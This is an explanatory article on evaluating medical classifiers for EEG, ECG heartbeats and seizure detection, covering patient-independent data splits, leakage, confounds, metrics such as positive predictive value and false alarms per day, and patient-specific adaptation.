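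Holding out one person at a time leaves the most people for training and shows how the classifier does on each individual. But an AUROC requires both cases and controls, so it can't be calculated for one person with a single diagnosis. Datta and Miranda Soberanis therefore mainly held out groups of people for the voice data and calculated the AUROC from all the test predictions together.

The method that gives the steadier estimate depends on the model. Baygin and colleagues simulated 100 studies of 80 independent cases each. For a stable linear model, the estimated accuracy varied between studies with a standard deviation of 5.5 points when they held out one case at a time and 6.0 points when they held out a tenth of the cases. For a decision tree, which can change a lot when one training case changes, the standard deviation was 8.8 points with one case held out and 7.5 with a tenth held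 out. Deep networks trained on a few dozen people probably behave more like the decision tree than the linear model.

Del Pup and colleagues recommend a scheme for each size of dataset:

- Up to 20 people: hold out one person for testing and another for stopping, in every combination, which means at most 380 networks.
- Up to 50 people: hold out one person for testing and a tenth of the others for stopping, which means at most 500 networks.
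- More than 50 people: use ten outer groups and ten inner groups, which always means 100 networks.

For datasets of up to 50 people, they prefer to use a group to decide when to stop training, because a network can overfit to a single person. Yet they recommend using a single person for datasets of 20 or fewer, where that argument applies at least as strongly. Three or four people might be better there, though that would leave fewer for training.

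Repeating a group split with new groups shows how much the result depends on the grouping, but the software may not make new groups. *GroupKFold*, a widely used tool in the scikit-learn library, assigns people to groups according to how many records they have. Datta and Miranda Soberanis shuffled the rows of their voice data ten times and got the same groups every time, so they switched to a related tool that shuffles the people. A study that reports ten repetitions of *GroupKFold* after shuffling only the rows has tested one division, and agreement between the repetitions does not show how stable the result is.

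### Differences between patients and controls that appear in every fold

None of these precautions removes a confound such as the age gap in Little's imagined study or the recruitment sites in the gait data, because the confound is present in every training and test set.

The 88-person EEG dataset has a milder problem, because its frontotemporal dementia patients are younger on average than its healthy participants (63.7 years versus 67.9). If ages in each group follow a bell curve with the reported spread, labeling everyone under 66 a patient would distinguish between these two groups with a balanced accuracy of about 62%. A network could do about as well on unseen people by detecting age alone.

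The Parkinson's task shows how researchers can reduce such problems. Del Pup and colleagues combined two datasets recorded with different equipment, one with 15 patients and 16 controls and the other with 25 of each. Because each dataset has nearly equal numbers of patients and controls, recognising the equipment does not help a model make the diagnosis. If all the patients had come from one dataset and all the controls from the other, the equipment would have revealed the diagnosis in every fold. The average ages of patients and controls also differ by less than half a year within each dataset.

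A network could also distinguish patients from healthy people by the effects of medication, since only the patients take drugs for Parkinson's disease. The researchers therefore used recordings taken at least 12 hours after each patient's last dose. Both datasets also contain recordings of the same patients on medication. Running a trained network on both kinds of recording would show how much its answers depend on the drugs.

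The study mixed the two datasets, so its networks trained on recordings from both sets of equipment. The results therefore don't show how the networks would perform at a third hospital. A stricter test would train on one dataset and test on the other. In a constructed example with three hospitals, Baygin and colleagues get 93% accuracy when all three supply training data, but 89%, 80% and 61% when they hold out each hospital in turn. A drop to 61% could come from differences in equipment, patients or diagnostic habits, but whatever the cause, it shows that the 93% can't be relied on elsewhere.

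Matching within a study can help separate the explanations. In the blood data, Datta and Miranda Soberanis noticed enrolment codes in the file names. Some codes covered both patients and controls, 18 of each in total. The others each covered only one group and together included 22 patients and one control. Predicting the diagnosis from only the kind of code someone had would give an AUROC of about 0.75.

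They then looked at patients alone, where the enrolment code could not serve as a proxy for the diagnosis. Gene activity still predicted the kind of code with an AUROC of 0.906, so the samples contained traces of how or when people had joined the study. Among the 36 people with mixed codes, the AUROC for the disease was 0.838, close to the 0.844 for everyone. The model was therefore probably detecting something besides recruitment, but with so few people the 95% interval for the 0.838 ran from 0.626 to 1. The same check would work for EEG or voice recordings, with the hospital or device in place of the enrolment code.

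## Heartbeat classification from the ECG

A normal heartbeat starts in the sinus node, a small patch of tissue in the heart's upper right chamber, and spreads down to the ventricles, the two lower chambers that pump blood out of the heart. Many beats that start elsewhere are harmless, but others point to a dangerous arrhythmia, or disturbed heart rhythm. A portable recorder captures on the order of 100,000 beats per patient per day, according to Moody's *Evaluating ECG Analyzers*. Doctors don't have time to inspect so many, so researchers train classifiers to label them.

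The usual labels come from a standard for testing such software, AAMI's *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST-segment measurement algorithms* (1998). AAMI is the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, a US body that writes standards for medical devices. Its five classes are:

- **Normal:** beats that start in the sinus node. The class includes beats from people with bundle branch block, in whom one of the pathways into the ventricles conducts poorly, so their "normal" beats look unusually wide.
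- **Supraventricular:** beats that start outside the sinus node but above the ventricles. They usually reach the ventricles by the normal route and look much like normal beats, so the main clue is that they come early.
- **Ventricular:** beats that start in the ventricles. Most are wide and oddly shaped.
- **Fusion:** a normal and a ventricular beat that overlap.
- **Unknown:** beats triggered by a pacemaker, and beats that experts cannot classify.

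As with seizures, a model cannot label a beat from the patient's identity alone, but a random split still lets it learn how each type of beat looks in the patients it is tested on.

### The MIT-BIH recordings

Most of this research uses the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which contains 48 half-hour recordings from 47 people (Moody and Mark, 2005). Boston's Beth Israel Hospital collected the recordings between 1975 and 1979. Every recording has two channels, each sampled 360 times a second. Two cardiologists independently checked the label of each of the roughly 110,000 beats and then settled their disagreements.

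According to PhysioNet, the website that distributes the database, the database's creators picked 23 recordings at random from more than 4,000 and chose the other 25 because they contained rare but important arrhythmias. Some of those 25 were included because they were likely to be difficult for software. The beat counts therefore don't show how common each arrhythmia is among patients in general.

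### The de Chazal split

The AAMI standard specifies how to score an algorithm but not how to divide the recordings between training and testing. The usual division comes from de Chazal, O'Dwyer and Reilly (2004), in *Automatic classification of heartbeats using ECG morphology and heartbeat interval features*. They left out the four recordings from people with pacemakers and divided the other 44 into two sets of 22. According to Silva, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification*, they began with odd and even recording numbers and then swapped some recordings to balance the beat types. The review gives these counts:

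| Beat type | Training half | Test half | Share of test half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45,866 | 44,259 | 89.0% |
| Supraventricular | 944 | 1,837 | 3.7% |
| Ventricular | 3,788 | 3,221 | 6.5% |
| Fusion | 415 | 388 | 0.8% |
| Unknown | 8 | 7 | 0.01% |
| All | 51,021 | 49,712 | 100% |

The balance is only approximate. The test half has almost twice as many supraventricular beats as the training half, and 14 of its 22 recordings come from the group chosen for rare arrhythmias, compared with 10 in the training half.

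De Chazal and colleagues compared 12 versions of a classifier on the first half, chose one, and tested it on the second half. The classifier was a statistical model, rather than a deep network, and used the shape of each beat and the time between beats. It found 75.9% of the supraventricular beats and 77.7% of the ventricular beats. Its positive predictive value, the share of beats assigned to a class that belong to it, was 38.5% for supraventricular beats and 81.9% for ventricular beats.

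The split is not quite subject-independent, because recordings 201 and 202 come from the same man, and 201 is in the training half while 202 is in the test half. Moody and Mark advise keeping the two recordings in the same half. The effect on overall accuracy is probably small, since even a gain of 20 percentage points on recording 202 would raise accuracy across the 22 test recordings by only about one point. Researchers can avoid the problem by leaving 202 out of the test.

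### How accuracy hides missed beats

A program that labels every beat "normal" would be 89.0% accurate on the test half without detecting any arrhythmias. A classifier that correctly labels 99% of normal beats, half of the ventricular beats and none from any other class would reach 91.4%.

Real classifiers also show this pattern. Silva and colleagues describe a network by Meng and colleagues that was 99.32% accurate on a large set of recordings from wearable devices but missed 17% of the supraventricular beats. Because overall accuracy can hide such errors, the AAMI standard calls for sensitivity, positive predictive value and the false positive rate, which is the share of beats outside a class that the software wrongly assigns to it.

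Averaging sensitivity over the five beat types keeps normal beats from dominating the result, but it gives the seven unknown beats in the test set the same total weight as the 44,259 normal ones. Classifying one more of those seven correctly raises the average by almost three percentage points.

### Eleven studies that used both tests

Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning-Based ECG Arrhythmia Classification*, reviewed 368 studies and found 11 that reported results both for patients seen in training and for new patients. These are the averages:

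| Measure | Patients seen in training | New patients | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.39% | 90.15% | 8.24 |
| Specificity | 99.19% | 93.86% | 5.33 |
| Sensitivity | 93.51% | 78.16% | 15.35 |
| Positive predictive value | 92.78% | 62.82% | 29.96 |

The average positive predictive value covers eight studies for seen patients and nine for new ones. The extra study had an unusually high value of 93.5%. Without it, the average for new patients is 59.0%, which is 34 points lower than for seen patients.

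Some of the 11 studies also changed things other than the split. One tested its network on 26 diagnoses at the hospital that supplied the training data, but on only six in a different dataset. The most comparable studies are the six that tested both a random split of MIT-BIH and the de Chazal split, and their drops in sensitivity and positive predictive value were even larger. Their average accuracy fell from 99.5% to 93.9% and their sensitivity from 91.7% to 71.9%. In the five that reported positive predictive value for both splits, it fell from 91.5% to 53.1%.

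Even these six comparisons do not isolate the effect of training on beats from the test patients. At least four used ten-fold cross-validation for the random split, which trains on 90% of the beats, while the de Chazal split trains on about half. The "unknown" class may also differ in size between the two splits. The full database contains about 8,000 pacemaker beats, which belong to this class, but the de Chazal split leaves out the recordings they come from. If a study kept those recordings in its random split, the class had thousands of beats there but only seven in the test on new patients.

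Another study found no drop in accuracy on new people, with 90.05% compared with 89.92% under the random split. It used PTB-XL, a German collection of 21,837 ten-second recordings from 18,885 people. Most people have only one recording, so even a random split of whole recordings puts few people in both the training and test sets.

### Why positive predictive value falls most

Positive predictive value depends on how many beats of a type there are, as well as on how well the classifier works. If P of N beats are of the type in question,

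$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times P}{\text{sensitivity} \times P + \text{false positive rate} \times (N - P)}$$

The test half has 1,837 supraventricular beats and 47,875 others. The first three rows of this table use invented error rates, and the last uses the rates that de Chazal and colleagues reported.

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Correct "supraventricular" labels | Wrong ones | PPV |
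|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.2% | 1,745 | 96 | 95% |
| 78% | 0.2% | 1,433 | 96 | 94% |
| 95% | 2% | 1,745 | 958 | 65% |
| 75.9% | 4.7% | 1,394 | 2,250 | 38% |

The positive predictive value for supraventricular beats hardly changes when a classifier misses many more of them, but it falls by 30 points when the classifier mislabels an additional 2% of the other beats as supraventricular. This mislabelling lowers accuracy by less than two points.

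New patients are likely to cause such mistakes because normal beats differ between people. A person with bundle branch block has wide beats that can look ventricular. If the network has trained on some of that person's beats, it can learn to label them as normal. Otherwise it may mislabel nearly all of them, and a half-hour recording contains about 2,300 beats. Suppose a classifier finds 95% of the ventricular beats in the test half, and its only false alarms are 2,000 normal beats from one patient. Those false alarms lower its positive predictive value for ventricular beats from 100% to 60%. Because there are only 22 test recordings, one unusual patient can largely determine the published figure.

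The AAMI standard requires results for each recording, which would reveal such a patient. Its summary figures mostly count every beat equally, because a single error can greatly change the result for a recording with few abnormal beats. But according to the standard, the spread of results across recordings is a better guide to how an algorithm will do on the next person.

A different mix of cases in the test data can also lower the positive predictive value. In one of the 11 studies, Andersen and colleagues tested a model that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers. On people from the database used to develop it, the model had a sensitivity of 98.98%, a specificity of 96.95% and a positive predictive value of 95.76%. On MIT-BIH, sensitivity rose to 99.82%, but specificity fell to 87.94% and positive predictive value to 51.71%.

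These figures imply that about 41% of the examples in the first test were atrial fibrillation, compared with about 11% in the second. If the share had stayed at 41%, the lower specificity would have reduced the positive predictive value only to about 85%. The network's weaker performance on the second database therefore explains about 11 points of the 44-point drop, and most of the drop occurred because atrial fibrillation was rarer there.

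### Later results on the same test half

On the de Chazal split, the five-class networks that Xiao and colleagues list range in accuracy from about 85% to 99.6% and in average sensitivity from 36% to 98%. Ventricular beats are easier to detect than supraventricular ones. One network found 91.8% of ventricular beats but only 61.4% of supraventricular beats. Another, which only had to detect premature ventricular beats, found 99.2% of them, with a positive predictive value of 98.6%.

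This difference is consistent with how the beats appear on the ECG. A ventricular beat usually has an abnormal shape, while a supraventricular beat differs from a normal one mainly by coming early, which depends on the patient's own rhythm. In someone whose rhythm is always irregular, many normal beats come early too.

The highest figures need caution because researchers have used the same 22 test recordings for two decades. De Chazal and colleagues chose their classifier before testing it on these recordings, but later researchers may have chosen among designs by their test scores, which would make the published figures too high. Moody warns that an algorithm can become tuned, perhaps unintentionally, to the recordings used to develop it, and that its results on them then poorly predict its performance elsewhere.

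Testing a network on another database as well helps to check for this. The review by Xiao and colleagues lists three networks with results both on the de Chazal test half and on other databases. For one of them, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), it gives only accuracy, which was 84.6% on the test half, 84.2% on the MIT-BIH supraventricular database and 95.4% on INCART, a Russian database. The table shows the other two:

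| Network | Test recordings | Accuracy | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues (2020) | de Chazal test half | 95.1% | 87.2% | 82.4% |
| He and colleagues (2020) | INCART | 91.6% | 88.0% | 65.3% |
| He and colleagues (2020) | MIT-BIH supraventricular database | 88.2% | 77.7% | 64.7% |
| Guo and colleagues (2019) | de Chazal test half | 93.7% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| Guo and colleagues (2019) | MIT-BIH supraventricular database | 75.3% | 47.4% | 61.7% |

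Some of these drops may reflect a different mix of beats, as in the atrial fibrillation study. But that alone can't explain why the network by Guo and colleagues found on average less than half of the beats of each type in the supraventricular database. A good result on the de Chazal test half therefore doesn't show that a network will work on patients from elsewhere.

Low-power networks for wearable monitors show the same gap between seen and new patients. Silva and colleagues describe a network by Xing and colleagues that was 98.26% accurate when 70% of the MIT-BIH data was used for training and 30% for testing, but 92.07% accurate on new patients. If the 92.07% comes from the standard test half, the network was only three percentage points more accurate than labelling every beat normal. The network's average sensitivity was 94.75% under the 70/30 split, but without the same measure for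 new patients, we can't tell how well it would detect their arrhythmias.

Balancing the classes can make a random-split test even easier. Ribeiro and colleagues duplicated rare beats so that every type was equally common. They reported 99.6% accuracy and sensitivity above 99% for every type, but did not keep training and test patients separate. If researchers duplicate beats before a random split, copies of the same beat can be in both the training and test sets. Holding out whole patients also prevents this, because all copies of a beat stay with the patient it came from.

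### Heart attacks and other lasting diagnoses

A heart attack damages part of the heart muscle and can leave lasting changes in the ECG. When researchers label every beat with the patient's diagnosis and split the beats at random, a network can identify the patient and output the label it learned for that patient, as in the Parkinson's and Alzheimer's studies.

The review by Xiao and colleagues also includes Fu and colleagues (2020), who trained a network to detect heart attacks and locate the damage. They used the PTB database, which contains 549 recordings of 290 people in Germany. With six possible answers, the network's accuracy was 99.11% when patients could appear in both the training and test data, and 62.94% when no patient could appear in both. This is the largest drop among the review's 11 studies.

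In this study, sensitivity and positive predictive value fell by almost the same amount, from about 99% to 64% and 63%. The network still did far better than the 17% expected from guessing among six equally common answers, so the ECG contains information about heart attacks that carries over to new people. The network might score above 62.94% if it only had to detect a heart attack, not locate it, because some of its errors could be confusions between locations.

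Tan and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. Its accuracy was 99.85% on people it had seen in training and 95.76% on new people. The data combined INCART with Fantasia, a set of recordings from 20 young and 20 elderly people in the United States. If all the patients came from INCART and all the healthy people from Fantasia, the network could have used differences in recording equipment to separate the two groups, even among new people, so the small drop in accuracy is weak evidence that it learned to recognize the disease.

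### Adjusting a model with five minutes of the patient's ECG

In 1997, Hu, Palreddy and Tompkins pointed out that a beat classifier which works well on its training database often fails badly on a different patient. Their remedy was to combine two classifiers. A general one learns from many people, and a local one learns from five minutes of the new patient's ECG, in which a doctor has labelled every beat. For a beat x and a beat type c, a combination of this kind calculates

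$$p(c \mid x) = g(x)\,p_{\text{general}}(c \mid x) + \big(1 - g(x)\big)\,p_{\text{local}}(c \mid x)$$

where g(x), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the general classifier gets for that beat. The local classifier knows the shape of this patient's beats, while the general one has seen types of beat that may not occur in the first five minutes.

*A patient adapting heartbeat classifier using ECG morphology and heartbeat interval features* (de Chazal and Reilly, 2006) describes a system in which a general classifier first labels the whole recording. An expert then checks and corrects a fraction of the beats, a local classifier trains on them, and the two classifiers together relabel the recording. Performance improved as the expert checked more beats, and even a small number helped considerably, including when they were all of one type. The reason may be that many errors come from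 misclassifying the patient's normal beats, which a few examples may be enough to correct.

Researchers often link the five minutes to the AAMI standard, which treats the first five minutes of every recording as a learning period and scores only the rest. Most devices need this time to learn the patient's underlying rhythm. But AAMI also requires the test to run without human intervention. An operator who could correct the output might get a perfect score with any device, so the test would measure the operator's skill. The description of the learning period does not mention expert labels. The 1998 text covers a device that adapts by itself during those five minutes, but not one that needs a cardiologist to label them. AAMI reaffirmed the current edition, *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST segment measurement* (2012), in 2020.

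The difference is easy to miss in research because the MIT-BIH database already contains the cardiologists' labels. A program can read them, so the experiment is reproducible and requires no new labeling. For a real patient, someone qualified would have to label about 380 beats before the adjusted model could start classifying.

Several methods try to reduce this work. In active learning, the software selects the beats whose labels would help it most, and the expert labels only those. *Active Learning Applied to Patient-Adaptive Heartbeat Classification* reports that this reduced the patient-specific training data needed by more than 90%. In *Patient-Specific Heartbeat Classification Based on I-Vector Adapted Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Mak and Cheung use a technique from speaker recognition to summarise five minutes of a patient's ECG in a single vector, which they then use to adapt a general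 network. Software can compute such a vector for speech without a transcript, so a similar method might adapt to a patient without any labelled beats.

Adjusting a classifier with labelled beats suits monitoring that lasts for hours or days, especially when a technician or cardiologist already reviews the recording. Checking the first five minutes, about 0.3% of a day, could improve the labels on around 100,000 later beats. This adjustment doesn't suit a ten-second ECG in an emergency department, or a watch that its owner uses without a clinician.

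Training on the first five minutes and testing on the other 25 keeps the data in time order, as monitoring requires. But such a short test, usually with the same electrodes in the same places, can't show whether the adjustment still helps the next day, after the patient has slept, exercised or replaced the electrodes. Finding out would require labelled recordings of the same patients on several days.

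## Seizure detection: general and patient-specific models

During an epileptic seizure, large groups of brain cells suddenly fire together. Most seizures last a few seconds to a few minutes, and a detector has to find them in hours or days of ordinary EEG.

Knowing what a patient's seizures look like helps to detect them, although recognising the patient doesn't in itself reveal when a seizure occurs. Most seizures begin with a rhythm on some of the electrodes, but the rhythm and the electrodes differ between people. Shoeb and Guttag (2010), in *Application of Machine Learning To Epileptic Seizure Detection*, point out that the start of one patient's seizure can closely resemble a harmless pattern in another patient. But one person's seizures tend to look alike if they start in the same part of the brain.

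### An experiment with 14 patients

The second experiment by Brookshire and colleagues used 128 hours of recordings from 14 people with epilepsy. The recordings contain 47 seizures, which last 47 minutes and 21 seconds in total. To balance the two classes, the researchers took an equal amount of non-seizure signal from the beginning of each patient's recordings and left out the rest. They converted the signal into images showing the strength of each frequency over time, cut these into 1.5-second segments, and trained a published convolutional network on them without changing its design.

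Accuracy was 79.1% with a random split of the segments (95% interval 78.8 to 79.4) and 65.1% on unseen patients (61.3 to 69.1), where guessing gives 50%. This 14-point drop is much smaller than the 47-point drop in the Alzheimer's experiment, in which the network could memorize each person's diagnosis. Because the network still did better than guessing on new patients, it probably learned something that seizures in different people have in common.

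Even the 65.1% may be too high. The non-seizure signal came from the first few minutes of each patient's recordings, and the seizures may have come hours later. Electrode contact changes over that time, so the network could have separated the classes partly by when the signal was recorded.

### Neighbouring segments of one seizure

The average seizure in this dataset lasts about a minute, or 40 segments. If a random split puts a tenth of the segments in the test set, about 36 of the 40 go into training. A test segment from the middle of the seizure then has a 99% chance of having at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The network is therefore tested on a seizure that was mostly in its training data, including the muscle activity and electrode contact specific to that minute.

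This leak makes the test too easy even for a model meant for one patient. Such a model may legitimately learn from the patient's earlier seizures, but when a new seizure starts, nobody has labelled any part of it yet.

Brookshire and colleagues did not measure how much of the 14-point drop came from this leak and how much from training on the patients' other seizures. Separating the two would require a third split that keeps each seizure whole but allows other seizures from the same patient in training. *EEG-based Epileptic Prediction via a Two-stage Channel-aware Set Transformer Network* (2025) reports a similar comparison for predicting seizures from the EEG that precedes them. For the same seven patients, sensitivity was 79.3% when the data were divided evenly and 72.6% when data from different seizures were kept apart. False alarms also fell, from 0.11 to 0.08 per hour, so the model may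 have been raising alarms less readily. In that case, leakage accounts for only part of the difference in sensitivity.

EEG recorded between seizures can cause the same leakage. Shoeb and Guttag criticise an earlier study that reported few false alarms after testing on non-seizure segments recorded close in time to the training segments. In their own work, they held out whole hours of EEG.

### The case for a patient-specific detector

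A patient-specific detector only has to work for one person. If that person's seizures always begin with the same rhythm over the right temple, a detector that recognises only that rhythm is good enough, even if it would fail on everyone else. The labels needed to train it may already exist, because people with hard-to-treat epilepsy often spend several days in a hospital monitoring unit, where staff record EEG and video and mark the seizures as part of normal care.

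Shoeb and Guttag built such detectors for 24 patients, 23 of them children. Every two seconds, their software measured the signal's energy in eight frequency bands on each of 18 channels. It combined three successive measurements into 432 numbers, which a support vector machine classified. They tested the detectors on 916 hours of EEG, most of which is now in CHB-MIT, a public database used in much of the later research.

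The detectors found 96% of 173 seizures, with a median delay of three seconds and a median of two false alarms per day. Reveal, a commercial detector trained on other people, found 61% and raised 33 false alarms per day on the same recordings. Reveal also used a different method, so the training data don't account for the whole difference. Still, the result showed that a fairly simple model could do well when trained on a few seizures from the patient it would monitor.

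In five randomly chosen patients, patient-specific detectors trained on one seizure missed more than 45% of the patient's other seizures, while those trained on three missed less than 5%. A detector can also be slow to detect an unusual seizure. Nearly all of one patient's seizures began with the same rhythm, but one began with a series of spikes, and the detector took 55 seconds to detect it.

### Testing on later seizures

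Shoeb and Guttag held out one recording at a time and trained on all the patient's others, including later ones. Dan, Pale and colleagues (2024), in *SzCORE*, a framework for evaluating seizure detectors, instead recommend a time-ordered test for patient-specific models:

1. Train on at least the first five hours of the patient's recordings, including at least one seizure.
2. Test on the next hour.
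3. Add that hour to the training data, retrain, and test on the following hour.
4. Continue to the end, then calculate the patient's results from all the test hours together.

If a seizure crosses the boundary between two hours, researchers should move the boundary. Otherwise, the model will train on the first part of the seizure and be tested on the rest.

*Importance of methodological choices in data manipulation for validating epileptic seizure detection* (Pale, Teijeiro and Atienza, 2023) compared time-ordered testing with holding out one seizure at a time, using random forests on CHB-MIT. Holding out one seizure at a time gave 3% to 7% higher F1 scores for detecting seizures, partly because it allows more training data. For a patient with six seizures, it always trains on five, whereas time-ordered testing trains on one, then two, and so on up to five, for an average of three. The time-ordered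 score is more realistic for a patient who starts using a detector after a single labelled seizure.

Even a very good result on a patient's later seizures doesn't show that the trained model would work on anyone else. If researchers repeat the whole procedure for many patients, the average result gives some evidence of how well the procedure would work for new patients, but only for those who also provide labelled seizures. The average may not apply to people with rare seizures either, because studies have to leave out patients with too few seizures to test on. SzCORE requires at least three seizures per person for this test, which rules out the Temple University seizure collection despite its 675 patients.

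### From accurate segments to false alarms per day

Suppose a classifier labels 99% of seizure segments and 99% of non-seizure segments correctly, giving it 99% accuracy on a balanced test. In CHB-MIT, only 0.32% of the recorded time is seizure. A day contains 57,600 segments of 1.5 seconds, so at that rate about 184 of them belong to seizures. The classifier would flag about 182 of these, along with about 574 non-seizure segments, so about three-quarters of its flags would be false.

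The number of false alarms also depends on when the errors happen. If the 574 misclassified segments all fall within a quarter of an hour, the patient may get only a few false alarms. If they are spread evenly over the day, there is one every two and a half minutes. A balanced set of segments can't show which pattern will occur, because it leaves out most of the day.

Pale and colleagues measured the effect of leaving out most of the non-seizure signal. On a balanced subset of CHB-MIT, their patient-specific models found nearly every seizure. When they trained and tested on the full recordings, the models found 80% to 95% of seizures. With the subset, the false alarm rate was also far too high, partly because the models had seen too little ordinary EEG to learn what it looks like. Pale and colleagues report that clinicians and patients may want fewer than one false alarm per day from a wearable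 device.

SzCORE recommends scoring whole seizures as well as individual samples. It counts a seizure as detected if an alarm overlaps any part of it, the 30 seconds before it or the 60 seconds after it. Any other alarm is false. It merges events less than 90 seconds apart and splits events longer than five minutes. The main results are sensitivity, positive predictive value, the F1 score and false alarms per day. The framework avoids accuracy and specificity because there is no definite number of non-seizure events in a day.

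Event-based results also depend on how researchers combine results across patients. If a detector finds all 20 seizures of one patient and misses the only seizure of another, its sensitivity is 95% when the seizures are pooled and 50% when the two patients' sensitivities are averaged. *RobustSeiz* (2026), which pools seizures, warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with those of a competition that averages over patients.

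It also recommends reporting the detection delay. Under the SzCORE rules, a detector that reacts 100 seconds after the start of a one-minute seizure still gets credit for it. That delay may be acceptable for counting seizures but is a serious problem for an alarm, because doctors treat a convulsive seizure that lasts five minutes as an emergency, and late treatment leads to worse outcomes.

### General detectors in the 2025 challenge

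Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*, tested 28 algorithms on 4,360 hours of recordings from 65 patients at a Danish epilepsy hospital. Three specialists had labelled the 398 seizures in the recordings. Teams could train their algorithms on any data they had, but never saw these recordings. They submitted finished software, which the organisers ran. The table shows some of the results, averaged over patients.

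| Algorithm | F1 | Sensitivity | PPV | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sz Transformer (winner) | 32% | 37% | 29% | 1.3 |
| Van Gogh Detect | 30% | 39% | 25% | 3 |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 30% | 58% | 21% | 14 |
| HySEIZa v1 | 24% | 60% | 15% | 13 |
| SeizFormer | 4% | 77% | 2% | 83 |
| STORM | 2% | 99% | 1% | 290 |

The winner missed almost two-thirds of the seizures in the average patient. STORM detected nearly all of them, but a constant alarm would also detect them. The scoring splits long events into five-minute pieces, so a constant alarm would count as 288 events per day, about the same as STORM's 290 false alarms.

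Nearly all the algorithms did much worse than their developers had reported on data they had chosen themselves. The new hospital, its equipment and the scoring rules could all have contributed to the drop, so it doesn't measure only the effect of unseen patients.

The failures were concentrated in certain patients. For 15 of the 65, none of the five highest-scoring algorithms detected any seizures. A doctor therefore can't learn much from average sensitivity about whether a general detector will work for a particular patient. Seizures that most algorithms missed were also shorter (median 48 seconds) than those that most algorithms found (median 118 seconds). The algorithms agreed less on false alarms, 91% of which were each raised by fewer than a quarter of the algorithms. Requiring several algorithms to agree might therefore remove many false alarms, though it would also miss some seizures.

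Dan and colleagues describe the best algorithms as competitive with commercial software, which had an F1 score of 44% in an earlier study. That description seems generous, even though the earlier study used different patients and slightly more lenient scoring.

The teams submitted their algorithms by February 2025, and newer networks may do better. *Attention-Enhanced Dual-Branch ConvNeXt-BiLSTM Network for Subject-Independent EEG Seizure Detection* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 97.5% when holding out one CHB-MIT patient at a time, with clearly weaker results for two patients. Calculating accuracy requires counting correct non-seizure answers, so this figure must refer to segments. We therefore can't compare it with the challenge results or use it to work out how many false alarms a patient would get in a day.

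### Adapting a general model to one patient

Researchers can also start with a general model and adjust it with a little data from the patient, much as ECG researchers do with five minutes of labelled heartbeats. De Rooij and Hunyadi (2025), in *Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines to Enable Efficient Transfer Learning for Seizure Detection*, compared this with the two alternatives, using electrodes behind the ears. Their models are compact classifiers rather than deep networks. To adapt one, they choose the weights W that minimise

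$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell\big(y_n, f_W(x_n)\big) + \mu\,\lVert W - W_{\text{general}}\rVert^2$$

The first term is the average error on the patient's N segments, and the second penalizes moving away from the general model. A larger μ keeps the model closer to the general one and fits it less closely to the patient's data.

The researchers studied 15 patients who each had at least five seizures. The patient-only and adapted models were trained on one of a patient's seizures and tested on the rest, while the general model was trained only on data from other people. The researchers set the alarm thresholds so that all three models detected about 63% of the seizures.

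| Model | F1 | PPV | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 49% | 58% | 12.0 |
| Patient only | 35% | 41% | 26.2 |
| Adapted | 52% | 60% | 5.2 |

The patient-only model did worst, which fits Shoeb and Guttag's finding that one seizure is too few to train on. Adaptation more than halved the general model's false alarms, but it lowered the F1 score for five of the 15 patients, mostly people for whom the general model already worked well. Choosing the best μ for each patient would have reduced false alarms to 4.2 per day, but the researchers could identify that μ only from the test results.

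A longer recording allows the model to keep adapting. Shahbazinia, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *Personalization on a Budget*, first trained a deep network on the other 23 CHB-MIT patients, then adjusted it with one labelled hour of the test patient's recording, which included a seizure. The software then selected segments that were classified as seizures or whose classification was uncertain. An expert would label these, and the network would train on them along with stored older segments. Each new segment was scored before the network could learn from it, so the test followed the order of the data.

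Without any data from the patient, the network had an event-based F1 score of 48% and 7.1 false alarms per day. Continued adaptation raised the F1 score to 70% and cut false alarms to 1.7 per day. Labelling every segment and updating once an hour gave almost the same F1 score but 5.2 false alarms per day. When the software chose the same amount of data at random, the F1 score was only 49% and false alarms rose to 20.8 per day, so adding patient data can make a detector worse.

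The unadapted network never received the first labelled hour, so the comparison doesn't show how much the later updates added. The researchers also tried different settings on the same patients, which may have slightly inflated the adapted results.

### What the labels cost

The adapted network needed an average of 6.5 minutes of labelled signal per day, not counting the first hour. Although the total is small, it came in about six batches a day, and each update has to wait until someone who can read EEG has labelled the batch. The network also won't select a seizure for labelling if it confidently classifies it as ordinary EEG, so it can't learn from that mistake.

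Brookshire and colleagues argue that patient-specific models have limited clinical use because they need a large labelled dataset from every patient, and that detectors for unseen patients are more realistic. Shoeb and Guttag's argument that routine care already supplies the labels is convincing for people who have had several seizures in a monitoring unit. It doesn't apply to someone who had none during the stay or has never had one. For a patient who has one seizure a month, collecting three would take about three months of recording.

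Electrodes implanted under the skin make such long recordings possible, but someone still has to find the seizures in them. Patients' diaries are a poor substitute for expert labels. The review *Seizure Detection Devices* reports that seizure counts from these implants often differed considerably from patients' own counts. *Ultra-long-term subcutaneous EEG recordings in ten epilepsy patients* (Van Norden, Kho and colleagues, 2025) also found discrepancies between reported seizures and the EEG. Its patients had the electrode for 441 days on average, but overall compliance with recording was only 27%.

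A general detector can reduce an expert's work by finding candidate seizures to check. *Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)*, a trial protocol, describes a deep network trained on EEG from 490 people and then optimised on implant recordings from 32. In nine patients, the network had an average sensitivity of 89% and 5.5 false alarms per day. That is about 38 false alarms per patient each week, which technicians will remove before a doctor sees the results. The confirmed seizures could later be used to train a patient-specific model, but the training data would still lack any seizures the general detector missed.

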